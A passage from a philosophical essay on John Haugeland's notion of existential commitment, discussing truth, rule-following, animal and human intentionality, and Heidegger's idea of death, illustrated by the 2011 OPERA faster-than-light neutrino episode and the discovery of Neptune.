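Haugeland's excluded zone suggests a reply. People have to be able to recognize results that their standards forbid, so what they report can't depend entirely on those standards being right. A player who decides that the game was never chess has to stop calling the piece a bishop, but can still say that a carved piece of wood is on a light square. The student can still say how long the trolleys took to pass between two marks, even if she gives up the law of momentum. A new theory has to explain these plainer reports, so it shares something with the old one. The reply is weaker for the cloud chamber, where without the physics, physicists can report little except streaks in a mist. Still, they can photograph the streaks, and any later theory has to explain them.

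McManus has a different way of avoiding idealism. Heidegger uses "Dasein" for the kind of being we are, and describes Dasein as understanding what things are. McManus thinks "Dasein" works like "know", a word that applies only where someone has succeeded. A creature with no grasp of what things are would not be Dasein, so there is no need to test whether Dasein's understanding fits the world. Being human does not guarantee this success. When philosophers go wrong about what things are, McManus says, they have misunderstood an understanding they already had and need to recover.

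How do we know that we have succeeded? McManus answers that anyone who doubts it must already be able to think that something might or might not be so, which is the ability they are doubting. This may show that we understand something, but not that we are right about momentum or that eighteenth-century chemists were wrong about phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off. Finding that out still requires the kind of testing Haugeland described.

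McManus has a stronger point when he says it is unclear how Haugeland's account applies outside science. Haugeland claimed that it also applies to a carpenter, but said very little about how. When a joint won't close, a carpenter can check the measurements and then the saw. If both are fine, it is much harder to say what he would be doubting.

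## What is an existential commitment, and what holds it in place?

Haugeland thought standards have no force unless someone refuses to let violations stand. A chess program might have the skill to detect that a bishop has moved from a dark square to a light one, but if it only prints a warning and carries on with the game, the warning changes nothing. In a passage that Jackman quotes in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Haugeland says that people who hold objects to standards need both the ability to tell whether the objects meet them and "a resolve not to stand for it if they don't". Someone with that resolve will find out what went wrong and fix it or, failing that, give up the game.

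The resolve does more than enforce standards that already exist. The rule book specifies how bishops move whether or not anyone cares, but it doesn't make any particular piece of wood a bishop. If two players don't care when a piece turns up on a square it couldn't legally have reached, the rule excludes nothing on their board, and they have no bishops for it to govern.

An existential commitment, as Haugeland used the term, is a person's own resolve to hold a domain to its standards, refuse to tolerate violations, and answer for the outcome.

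### Promises, customs, preferences and habits

"Truth and Rule-Following" explains existential commitment largely by contrast. In phrases Steven Crowell quotes in *Commitment*, it is a "resilient and resolute first-person stance" whose authority comes "from nowhere other than itself", and it is "no sort of obligation" and no "communal status". Bennett Helm complains in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (2017) that Haugeland never gives a clear account of it, but the contrasts narrow it down a good deal.

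A promise creates an obligation to another person, who can release the promiser from it or complain if he breaks it. A chess player who lets a bishop move against the rules has wronged nobody if his opponent doesn't mind, but he has stopped playing chess. People can also keep a promise without caring about its point. A student who has promised her supervisor to check the cables might check every one without caring whether theory and observation agree.

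People enforce custom through disapproval, which, as Crowell says, doesn't affect a non-conformist who is indifferent to it. The person Haugeland has in mind would object to the bishop even if everyone else let it pass.

People usually give up a preference when it becomes too hard to keep, and there is nothing wrong with that. The John Templeton Foundation's *Devotion Without Fanaticism* contrasts passing preferences with the commitments that last through great difficulty and shape a life. It calls the deepest of these devotion, which it describes as strong but not rigid. Haugeland needs a similar combination, in which a commitment survives trouble but the person can still give up standards that keep failing.

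Dispositions are harder to separate from commitments. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) points out that "desire" can mean either. A desire to smoke may be an urge, or it may be something the person thinks he ought to act on. If an urge fades, nothing has gone wrong, but someone who doesn't do what he thinks he ought to has failed by his own standard. Haugeland means something of the second kind. But commitments also show up in what people tend to do, so to an observer a firm commitment to checking results may look just like a strong habit of checking them.

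The commitment is also existential, meaning that it concerns who the person is. Crowell borrows Heidegger's example of a lecturer who finds the blackboard badly placed. Its position is bad only in relation to teaching, and it bothers her because she is trying to be a teacher. Unlike writing a lesson plan, trying to be a teacher isn't a task she can finish. She can succeed or fail at being a teacher for as long as she keeps trying to be one.

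### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In 2011, physicists had to deal with an apparently impossible result. Haugeland had died the year before, so the example is not his, but it fits his description closely. OPERA, an experiment in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September, the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, neutrinos cannot travel faster than light.

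The team had already spent months looking for a mistake. Light travels about 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds, so an error in the distance could explain the result only if it was about that large, and surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. Chance was also an unlikely explanation, since the team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos. The team published the result without a theory to explain it and asked other physicists to examine it.

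Most physicists did not believe it, and other findings supported them. When a star exploded in a neighbouring galaxy in 1987, its neutrinos reached Earth about three hours before its light, which had taken longer to get out of the star. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't decisive. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow then calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light should have lost much of their energy on the way to Italy, and OPERA's had not.

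In the autumn CERN shortened the beam's pulses from about ten microseconds to about three nanoseconds. With the original pulses, the team could only compare the overall pattern of arrivals with the overall shape of the pulses, but now it could match each neutrino to its own pulse. The team detected twenty neutrinos, and they still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

Over the winter the team checked its timing equipment and found a loose connection in an optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver. The fault delayed the signal by more than 70 nanoseconds, so the laboratory's clock ran behind and recorded each arrival as earlier than it was. A second fault, in the clock itself, had partly hidden the first. In March 2012 another experiment in the same laboratory, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from CERN and found them no faster than light. By that summer OPERA's own corrected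 figure agreed.

The physicists noticed a violation, refused to accept it and repaired what had caused it. They also persisted despite hardship. They kept looking for months after the obvious checks had found nothing, and two of the team's leaders resigned that March. A fifth sign would have been giving up a failed standard for good reason. The physicists did not have to do this because relativity survived, though a number of theorists had spent the autumn working out what might replace it. An observer can look for these five signs of commitment in a person or, with more room for dispute, in a machine.

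In a late essay that Pedersen summarises in his review of *Giving a Damn*, Haugeland says that to take a claim as a law is to "insist or require that empirical results be compatible with it". Pedersen explains that this means suspecting the experiment first when a result conflicts with the law, not throwing out every such result. That was reasonable when OPERA reported faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011, because relativity had passed a century of tests. If relativity had failed half of them, refusing to believe OPERA would have been stubborn.

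The episode does not show why the physicists behaved as they did. Someone who cared only about her reputation might have rechecked the cables just as carefully, because missing a loose cable would have damaged her reputation.

Wolfgang Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, says that following any rule takes the resilience Haugeland described. A person who follows a rule tries again when she fails and corrects her mistakes when she notices them, because she has some idea of why the rule matters. Huemer imagines anthropologists visiting a community that has never had competitive games. Someone in the community finds the anthropologists' chess set and an excellent translation of the official rules. Huemer doubts that the community could learn to play from the translation, since its members would have no idea why anyone should care about winning.

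Huemer admits that resilience is hard to identify from outside. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought we could recognise a person correcting a slip of the tongue even without knowing their language. Huemer agrees about people, but thinks it may be very difficult or even impossible to tell whether a system very different from us is correcting itself.

### Is conscience a higher-priority rule?

In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, Haugeland tries to show that commitment is more than following the right rule. Otherwise, a programmer could make a computer committed by giving it that rule. He distinguishes several senses of "following". The moon follows a rule about its orbit only in the sense that every physical object follows some rule. A computer follows rules in a more interesting sense, because it reliably acts on whatever rules someone gives it in the right code. People can do that too,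 up to a point, but they can also refuse.

He dismissed as absurd and vile the reply that conscience is only a program with a higher priority. He describes refusing as "standing up and deciding who one is", but someone who accepted the reply could say that this is just what running such a program feels like. So he asserts his view without arguing for it, though one can reconstruct reasons he might have given.

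He may have thought the reply vile because it makes it hard to hold people responsible for what they do. Suppose an officer orders two soldiers to fire on a crowd, and one obeys while the other refuses. If each soldier is only running the program at the top of his list, they differ in their programming, and it becomes hard to say why we should blame one and admire the other. This is a good reason to wish the reply were false, but it isn't evidence that it is. Someone could also accept that a ranking of rules explains what each soldier did and still hold both responsible.

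The charge of absurdity suggests a different argument. If a person needs a rule for choosing which rule to follow, she will need another rule for choosing that one, and so on without end. At some point she has to act without a further rule. Crowell similarly says that no maxim amounts to trying to be a teacher. Huemer adds that a real rule-follower must be able to break a rule on purpose when following it would be wrong. For example, a nurse might let a dying patient's daughter in after visiting hours. The hospital could write that exception into its rules the next day, but the nurse could already see what she ought to do without it.

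This shows that there is not always a further rule to follow, but that is true for computers as well. A processor carries out its instructions because engineers built it to do so, not because it follows another rule requiring it to. Haugeland would still have to explain why, when there is no further rule, a person makes a decision while a computer merely does what its construction makes it do.

His remark that a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program doesn't explain this, because it is about the level at which a machine runs its code. A functionalist can object, as Haugeland did to Searle, that what is true of the processor need not be true of the whole system. A nerve cell can't refuse to fire when its chemistry makes it fire, but we don't conclude that a person made of nerve cells can't refuse an order. Haugeland may still be right that computers can't refuse the way people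 can, but he needs another argument.

### Can I release myself?

If a commitment's only authority is its own, the person who made it can apparently cancel it. Joseph Rouse, whom Crowell quotes, borrows a comparison from Kierkegaard to say that such a commitment has the authority of a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate. For example, a chess player may object to the bishop on d3, but nothing stops him from leaving it there once he would rather do so.

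Crowell looks for something that could bind a person more firmly, but finds that a person could escape each candidate in a similar way. He says that a law without legitimacy is only custom backed by punishment, so a revolutionary who doesn't fear punishment can ignore it. He also considers Christine Korsgaard's idea of a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself, such as being a parent. Korsgaard admits that people can stop caring about such a role, but argues that they must still value being human, because humans are animals that need reasons to act. Crowell objects that even if this is true of us, it is only a fact, and no obligation follows from it.

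Crowell takes his own answer from Heidegger. A person can give up teaching or chess, but how to live will always be an open question for her. Even if all her roles came to seem pointless, she would still have to treat something as a reason for what she did next. So she always has to account for her reasons, including her reasons for dropping a commitment.

He may be right about this, but it doesn't help much with the bishop. A physicist who accepted OPERA's first result because she was tired of checking would have had a reason, but a bad one by the standards of physics, and on Crowell's view she is free to abandon those standards.

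Haugeland's point about giving up the game suggests a better reply. The player is free to quit, but he can't make the bishop's position legal by deciding that it is. If he lets it stand, he also loses the win he was hoping for, because there is no longer a game to win, whereas rebels who overthrow a monarch still have a country. The same is true in physics. OPERA relied on GPS for its timing, and GPS works only because engineers use relativity to correct the satellites' clocks. Someone who set relativity aside to save the neutrino result would have had to explain why she still trusted the clocks. She could give up the whole framework, but not just the inconvenient part.

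This reply partly supports Rouse, who thinks the question is how something already at stake in our situation can have a hold on us, and that asking how people commit themselves won't answer it. The player who wants to win can't waive the rule because he already has something to lose. A player with nothing at stake could stop whenever he liked, and Haugeland's account gives him no reason to carry on.

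### Does anyone else have to hold me to it?

Haugeland insisted that each person makes the commitment for himself or herself. According to Pedersen's review of *Giving a Damn*, Helm thinks this leaves out an essential commitment to a community whose members hold one another responsible for what they believe. Helm imagines someone who makes up new rules for the chess pieces and claims to be committed to those. When others call a move illegal, he answers that it is legal in his game. A scientist could escape criticism in the same way by claiming to inhabit a different "science world".

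Haugeland can answer part of this. If the man changes his rules whenever they get him into trouble, they exclude nothing and he is not committed to them. But if he sticks to his new rules even when they make him lose, he seems to have everything Haugeland asks for, and he still has no reason to listen to anyone who plays ordinary chess. This hardly matters in chess, because the others can find another opponent. It matters more in science, where people who disagree usually think they are talking about the same world.

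Others argue that responsibility in general depends on the practice of holding people responsible. In *On being and holding responsible*, Chauncey Maher defends a version of this view, taken from Wallace, that says we should explain what it is to be morally responsible for an act through the norms for holding someone responsible for it. Smith had objected that this confuses being responsible with being a proper target of active blame, which requires more, but Maher replies that her objection does not undermine the view.

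Maher's subject is moral responsibility, but if the same goes for responsibility for a measurement, Haugeland would not have to give up much. A norm for holding people responsible can apply to someone whom nobody is holding responsible. If a technician working alone at night invents a reading, it would be right to blame her even if nobody ever finds out. Haugeland would have to concede, though, that the responsibility she takes on is by its nature something other people could hold her to, which makes his "first-person stance" less private than the phrase suggests.

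In practice, scrutiny from other people is much of what keeps a commitment in place. The OPERA team asked for scrutiny, and ICARUS repeated the measurement with its own detector. Rivals often check a result more thoroughly than the people who want it to be true. But if every physicist checked only to avoid criticism, they could all agree to go easy on one another and nobody would have a motive to object, so at least some of them have to care about how neutrinos actually behave.

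### Does it have to be felt?

In 1979 Haugeland rested his case on embarrassment, guilt and self-respect. In 1998 he wrote of resolve, which seems possible without much feeling. Helm says we can make sense of caring only through "holistic rational patterns of emotions". A speaker in a talk published by Biola University makes the stronger claim that different types of emotion constitute different kinds of caring. The speaker also says that people hold one another to norms through emotional responses, which philosophers call reactive attitudes. If both claims are right, a commitment without emotion would be empty, and nobody could hold anyone else to it.

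Suppose a man says he cares about his garden. We would doubt him if he didn't worry when frost was forecast, wasn't upset when it killed his roses and felt no relief when it spared them. These emotions are connected, because someone who worries about the frost has reason to be relieved when it passes. Similarly, it would be odd for a physicist to say that OPERA's result mattered to her if it never worried her and she felt nothing when the team found the loose connection.

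But some people stay calm and check everything. If such a physicist had spent the winter testing one component after another, few colleagues would have taken her calm for a lack of commitment. Helm's account can allow for her because it concerns patterns, and a pattern can hold even if a few emotions are missing.

The emotions' contribution is less clear. Perhaps they matter for what they do, as when worry keeps a person's attention on the strange result and relief lets her stop looking. In that case Helm has described how resolve works from day to day, and a functionalist could agree with him. Or perhaps the emotions matter because someone feels them. Then a system could show all five marks and still have no commitment, which is the hollow-shell argument that Haugeland thought less promising in 1981.

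The first option suits Haugeland better, and it helps distinguish a commitment from a habit. Suppose nobody can get at the laboratory's equipment for a month. A physicist who checks cables out of habit will find something else to do, but one who cares about the result will be frustrated and will probably search the old data for the fault.

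## Do animals and people who only follow custom have genuine intentionality?

If thoughts are about things only because somebody holds to standards, it is unclear whether a dog looking for its ball has thoughts about the ball, or whether a person who does what everyone else does and never wonders why has thoughts about anything. Haugeland's answer changed. In 1990 he sided with philosophers who traced original intentionality to shared custom. By 1998 he thought custom was not enough, and in 2002 he called animal intentionality "ersatz".

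### The baseball map

Haugeland's "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990) surveys philosophers who wanted to explain intentionality as part of the natural world, and arranges them around the three bases of a baseball field. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (Veit 2022) reviews these positions again.

The neo-Cartesians, at first base, locate original intentionality inside the head. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that people think in an inner language, whose symbols the brain manipulates much as a computer would. On this view, printed words get their meaning from thoughts. In a passage quoted in Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread*, Haugeland observes that "book symbols just sit there", while thoughts constantly interact and change. But the symbols in a computer interact too, so activity alone can't explain original intentionality. The symbols have to interact in ways that suit what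 they mean, which Haugeland called semantic activity.

Neo-behaviourists start from what a system does. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. Haugeland objected with the example of a mousetrap. We could say that it wants to kill a mouse, believes that snapping will do it, and believes that a mouse is within reach. This predicts the snap correctly, but it seems wrong to credit a mousetrap with beliefs and desires. Dennett can answer that anyone who knows about the spring already expects the snap, so the beliefs add nothing. That answer excludes the mousetrap but not a chess program, whose next move is hard to predict without supposing that it is trying to win. Dennett accepts this, since he sees no principled line between having beliefs literally and having them "as if".

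The neo-pragmatists, among whom Haugeland listed Heidegger, Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and himself, hold that original intentionality is a social institution maintained by "communal conformism". People copy one another and correct anyone who deviates, which establishes proper ways to use tools and words. Haugeland admitted that, on this view, animals, asocial robots and even human beings who grew up alone lack original intentionality.

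Veit also reports Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne's point that a child has to be intelligent to learn a community's practices. If intelligence already requires intentionality, she can't get her intentionality from those practices. Hutto and Satne hope that the three positions can solve this problem together. Veit doubts that combining three failed positions will work, and thinks philosophers should take more seriously the view that nothing is about anything. Haugeland could hardly have accepted that view, since he wanted to explain how claims can be wrong.

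### What can a bird get wrong?

In "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland argued that neither biology nor society could supply the norms for telling the truth. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, examines his case against biology, which uses an imaginary species of insect-eating bird. Where these birds evolved, most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are harmless, and the birds have a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. One day a healthy bird in good light rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless.

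Haugeland thought there were no grounds for saying that a bird that rejects a harmless yellow butterfly has mistaken it for a poisonous one. The response can't "mean" anything except what normally sets it off, which is a yellow butterfly, and a yellow butterfly was there. If the bird had damaged eyes and rejected a blue one, that would be a malfunction, like a weak heart. On this view, malfunction is the only kind of mistake that biological norms allow for.

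Ruth Millikan's theory of biological functions allows an animal's inner state to be false even when nothing in the animal is broken. Roughly, the proper function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists. Hearts pump and also thump, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Millikan applies the same idea to inner states and signals. What a state represents depends on what had to be true for acting on it to help the creature's ancestors. Suppose avoiding yellow butterflies helped a bird's ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous. The state that makes the bird avoid a yellow butterfly then represents the butterfly as poisonous, and it is false when the butterfly is harmless.

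A signal can keep its meaning even if it is false most of the time. In Millikan's example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Suppose that only one slap in a hundred comes when there really is a predator, and that staying up when there is one is a thousand times as bad for a beaver as the effort of a dive. Ignoring a slap is then, on average, ten times as bad as diving, so beavers do best to dive every time. The slap still means danger, because the few real dangers explain why beavers slap and dive at all.

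Toribio agrees that Haugeland overlooked this kind of error, and calls it mindless misrepresentation. People are prone to it too. If an optical illusion makes Toribio see ten steps outside her house instead of twelve, and she falls, she has misrepresented the steps even though her eyes work perfectly. She contrasts this with the case of Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Joe should have done better, and we can ask him for his reasons. Toribio calls this cognitive error, and thinks that biological theories can't explain it.

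She compares mindless misrepresentation to excusable ignorance in law. A court in Sudan acquitted a man who heard a noise in the crops, took it for a marauding monkey, threw his fish spear and killed a woman who was cutting grain. The comparison also shows a difference that her classification blurs. The court had to consider whether the man was to blame, but the bird needs no excuse because it could not have been to blame.

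So Haugeland was wrong to say that biology can account only for breakdowns. In Millikan's theory, whether the bird's state is false depends on the butterfly. But the beavers have nothing to correct after a false alarm. If they dived only when they were sure of danger, they would be right more often, but more of them would die. A physicist might also tolerate a detector whose alarms were false ninety-nine times in a hundred, but she would have to find out which alarms were false before she could claim to have detected anything.

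### When everyone is in step

A custom allows for a different kind of failure. A visitor who offers his hand in a town where people bow has done the wrong thing, even though nothing in him has malfunctioned. But *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's point that greetings, unlike cows, can never "stand up to" people's skills in dealing with them. A child whose village has taught her to call distant cows deer is wrong about the animals, even though she has met every demand the village makes of her.

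This is a good argument against conformism, which was Haugeland's position in 1990. Whether it works against Brandom, his colleague at Pittsburgh, is less clear, because Brandom developed a much more demanding social account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't understand what it says, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. To make a claim, a speaker has to take part in giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a coin is copper is committed to its conducting electricity. She loses any right to say that it is made of wood, and she has to defend her claim if someone challenges it. Other people may repeat the claim on her authority. Speakers keep score of what the others are committed to and entitled to say.

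For Brandom, a commitment is a position in this practice that a speaker can hold whether or not she cares, while for Haugeland it is a personal resolve. But Brandom does not make the majority right by definition, because nobody keeps an official score. A villager who walks up to the cow can say that the others have mistaken a cow for a deer. She is describing their belief in terms of what she thinks is there, and someone else may later describe her beliefs the same way. Because they all distinguish between what people are committed to and what is true, they can make sense of the idea that they are all wrong.

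A community can keep score of its members' claims and still be lax about testing them. A community of astrologers, for example, might believe that a certain position of Mars makes a man quarrelsome. When they meet a placid man born under it, they explain that Venus softened the effect. They give reasons, catch one another's mistakes and keep careful score, but they test nothing because they make an exception for every case that doesn't fit. Brandom can say that their claims have little content because they exclude so little. That seems right, but for the claims to exclude more, someone has to refuse to accept such excuses.

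Brandom's account allows for that person, since any scorekeeper may turn out to be right against all the others, but it doesn't explain why she would go to the trouble. Haugeland's notion of resolve does explain this, so perhaps he added a motive to Brandom's account rather than a new source of norms. If so, the two accounts are closer to each other than either is to the conformity of the town where everyone bows.

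### Ersatz, ordinary and authentic

The 2002 essay *Authentic intentionality* introduced new labels for three kinds of intentionality. According to *Computationalism* (2011), a review of the volume in which the essay appeared, Haugeland called intentionality "ersatz" if it only looks like the real thing, as in animals, robots and anything else we describe as if it had beliefs and desires. He called the other two kinds "ordinary" and "authentic", and both count as genuine.

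In his interview with Pagondiotis, he explained that ordinary and authentic intentionality differ in the kind of responsibility they involve. Ordinary responsibility means caring whether theory and observation agree, and working to resolve the conflict when they don't. Authentic responsibility also means facing the possibility of having to give up the whole theory. These labels are independent of the distinction between original and derivative intentionality, so a map's intentionality can be both derivative and genuine.

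The new labels do not match the 1998 argument, which placed custom between biology and commitment. Following custom does not amount to ordinary intentionality, since someone who bows because everyone bows isn't trying to resolve any conflict between theory and observation. A chemist who spends her life solving problems within a theory she never questions does have ordinary intentionality. Even a man who takes all his manners and opinions from his neighbours tries to resolve a conflict of this kind when he searches the house because his keys aren't where he left them. "People who only follow custom" may therefore be a very small group.

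Haugeland distinguished genuine from ersatz intentionality because he thought the genuine kind presupposes a capacity for objective knowledge, meaning beliefs that are true of objects "nonaccidentally". He made this case for scientific knowledge and was convinced that, with more work, he could make it for common sense. The reviewer disagrees, objecting that we have the methods of science precisely because people don't usually come to know things that way, and that some of our knowledge is innate or bodily.

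The objection is fair, but some everyday knowledge has the structure Haugeland described. A shepherd takes forty sheep out in the morning and counts thirty-nine in the evening. He counts again, looks for a gap in the wall and goes back up the hill with a lantern. Although he has no theory of sheep, he sees that the two counts conflict, and he won't accept that one of his sheep has ceased to exist.

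That structure is harder to find in riding a bicycle. A rider who wobbles has to correct her balance, but she has no conflicting findings to reconcile. In the interview, Haugeland says that skills like this must still be in touch with the world, because people could not improve them unless the world delivered a verdict "in the form of success or failure". The world corrects animals' skills in the same way. A young squirrel that misjudges a jump falls, and later it judges such jumps better. Haugeland can still say that the squirrel only learns what works, but by his own account much of what people know is also just knowledge of what works.

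### Animals that check

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can act for reasons of their own, and make mistakes, without being able to use those reasons in every context. She calls these limited abilities "islands of practical rationality". In the 1990s, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson ran an experiment with chimpanzees that illustrates how small these islands can be. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenters gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to her. To get more sweets, she had to point to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals she had already learned, she began to choose the smaller number. She could act on her reason for choosing the smaller amount when she saw numerals, but not when she saw food.

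Some apes also seem to notice when they don't know something. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that had not seen which tube it was in were more likely to bend down and look before they chose. They looked because it was a good way to get food they wanted, not because they were committed to a standard. But their behavior is still much closer to the shepherd's second count than to a mousetrap, and using a single label for everything from mousetraps to chimpanzees hides that difference.

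Joseph Rouse gives a reason to take animals more seriously. While Millikan derives biological norms from a species' past, Rouse looks at how living things keep their way of life going in surroundings they partly make, as beavers do when they build dams. A beaver can fail at this, so something is at stake for it, whereas nothing is at stake for a mousetrap. Rouse treats human practices, including science, as part of our own biological way of life. This helps explain why anyone has a stake in a practice to begin with, a question Haugeland left open. We are already living in ways that can go well or badly before we resolve to do anything.

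Rouse accepts that people and beavers differ in some respects. Doctors can argue about whether medicine should prolong life or relieve suffering when it can't do both, but beavers can't argue about what a dam is for. He can accept this difference without calling the beaver's intentionality fake. But his view doesn't solve the problem of the tail slap, the beaver's alarm signal. A way of life can thrive even when many of its alarms are false, so an interest in keeping it going isn't yet an interest in the truth. Haugeland was right to look for something more, but this is a reason to think that animals have less intentionality than we do, not that they have only an imitation of it.

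### What do the rest of us borrow?

Infants are a harder case, because they will grow into people who can take responsibility. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, eleven-month-old babies watched a toy that seemed either to pass through a wall or to float in the air. When given the toy, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They had noticed that something was wrong and were apparently investigating it. They could hardly have been answering for their standards, and they had had little time to learn their community's customs. Haugeland might say that they have a capacity they can't yet fully use. Even so, a baby banging a toy on the table already seems to be dealing with it as an object.

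Haugeland spoke most directly about adults who never question anything. He told Pagondiotis that the distinctively human kind of original intentionality presupposes authentic responsibility "at least sometimes and in some people". So he did not require everyone to have this responsibility, but he left unclear what the others get from those who do.

Suppose a nurse takes the temperature of a patient who is sitting up and talking, and the thermometer reads 60°C. She doesn't believe the reading, because nobody could be alive at that temperature, and she tries a second thermometer, which reads 37°C. She has noticed and resolved a conflict without ever wondering whether temperature exists. Physicists once had to consider that question, because alcohol and mercury thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between. In the 1840s the French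 physicist Victor Regnault spent years finding out which kinds of thermometer gave consistent results. If none had, physicists might have had to conclude that their thermometers were not all measuring the same thing.

The nurse's belief has its own aboutness. It is about this patient, whom Regnault never met, and she checked it herself, using a standard she borrowed from people like him. If her belief got its aboutness from them, as a map does from a cartographer, most human thought would be derivative. Hilary Putnam pointed out that people can talk about gold even if they can't tell it from brass, because experts can. The nurse depends on others in a similar way, except that they contributed a willingness to find out whether the standard worked at all.

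The responsibility might also belong to a larger whole. Adams and Maher discuss Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. They argue that thinking can be spread across Otto and his notebook if they take responsibility as a whole system. The idea might extend to the nurse, the thermometer makers and the physicists. But Otto's notebook takes no responsibility by itself, and in a hospital everyone might assume that somebody else was taking it, whereas Haugeland wanted particular people to take it on for themselves.

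Suppose that everyone who would ever have been willing to reconsider the idea of temperature died last night. The nurse's belief this morning would still be about her patient. So ordinary thought can't depend from moment to moment on the few people who have authentic responsibility, though it could depend on them over a longer period. If thermometers began to disagree and nobody was willing to ask whether the standard had failed, people would find an excuse for each bad reading, and after enough excuses a temperature reading would rule out almost nothing. A practice would then need authentic responsibility to keep its measurements informative over generations, which is a weaker claim than Haugeland's word "prerequisite" suggests.

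## Why does the account bring in death and the collapse of a world?

Someone with authentic responsibility is prepared to give up a whole framework if it keeps failing. Haugeland believed that Heidegger's discussion of death in *Being and Time* (1927) describes this readiness. He made the case in "Truth and Finitude" (2000) and returned to it in "Death and Dasein" (2007), both of which are in his posthumous collection of writings on Heidegger. According to a review of *Dasein Disclosed*, the book he left unfinished is a commentary on the first division of *Being and Time*. Heidegger discusses death in the second division, so we have to rely on the essays for Haugeland's reading of it.

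Thomson (2024), in *Death and Demise in Being and Time*, quotes Haugeland's claim that death is "the fulcrum of Heidegger's entire ontology", meaning Heidegger's account of what it is for anything to be. Understanding this claim requires five of Heidegger's terms, each of which has an everyday example in the life of a fishing village.

### Heidegger's vocabulary

Heidegger calls the kind of being we are "Dasein", an ordinary German word for existence. Dasein's understanding is mostly unspoken. Children in the village learn, long before they can explain it, that a rope is a mooring line, a red dawn is a reason to stay ashore, and a woman can be a skipper.

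Haugeland took Dasein to be the way of life that people share, whereas most readers take it to be an individual person. *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of ‘Dasein’* quotes his description of the dispute as "approximately, me against everybody else". In *Dasein*, Haugeland (2013) compares people's relation to Dasein with that of baseball games to baseball. Baseball consists entirely of its games, but without baseball nothing could be a baseball game. On his later view, a language or a science can be Dasein, though it exists only in the lives of particular people.

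Heidegger uses the word "care" for the unity of such a life. A careless skipper has care as much as a devoted one, since it has little to do with tenderness. She is working towards something, such as paying for her boat or being someone others will trust at sea. She started from a harbour, a family and a debt she did not choose, and right now she is busy with a torn net. Her own life is at issue for her in all of this, because she can live it well or badly.

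Unlike fear, which is always of something in particular, such as a storm, anxiety has no particular object. Suppose the skipper wakes one morning and nothing threatens her. She still knows what the boat and the nets are for, but none of it gives her a reason to get up. Heidegger says that someone in this state is not at home in the world, and Thomson notes that Heidegger thought genuine anxiety was rare and very hard to endure. The village's usual answers no longer motivate her, so if she goes back to sea, she will have to decide to do it for herself.

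Heidegger defines death as "the possibility of the impossibility of existence in general." On Haugeland's reading, the skipper is "toward death" when she lives with the possibility that her whole way of life will stop making sense. This shows in how she fishes, even if she doesn't brood about it, for example in whether she takes shrinking catches seriously when her neighbours explain them away.

Resoluteness is living by a commitment while being ready to give it up if it proves unworkable. A resolute skipper mends her nets and trains her son to succeed her, but she would stop fishing if the fish were gone. Heidegger says that resolute people hold themselves free to take a resolution back, and Haugeland made this remark central to his reading.

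### What dies, and why it matters for truth

Haugeland took death, in Heidegger's sense, to be the collapse of a whole way of making sense of things. Heidegger distinguishes it from perishing, which is what happens when an organism stops working, and from a person's demise, which Haugeland treated as a social event, the kind that makes a husband a widower and lets the heirs inherit. If a skipper drowns, her neighbours mourn her and go on fishing, and they still know what boats are for, so their way of making sense of things survives. People can also correct a mistake of fact and then, as Haugeland put it, "life goes on", but when their understanding of what things are collapses, the life that depended on it can't go on.

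Haugeland needed such an extreme idea because of what he thought truth requires. An astronomer who would never give up her law of gravity can blame the telescope, the arithmetic or an unseen body whenever a planet is out of place. She would keep the law whatever the planets did, so her belief in it doesn't depend on how they move. Another astronomer, who drops the law at the first stray reading, never finds out whether the telescope was at fault, and his testing is the farce that Haugeland warned against.

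Neither astronomer has made the kind of commitment Haugeland described. The one who drops the law lacks even ordinary responsibility, and the one who can't drop it lacks authentic responsibility.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was about two arcminutes from where astronomers expected it to be. The gap was only about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, but it was far more than instrument error could explain. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's law of gravity might not hold exactly at such a distance. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's prediction on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted place.

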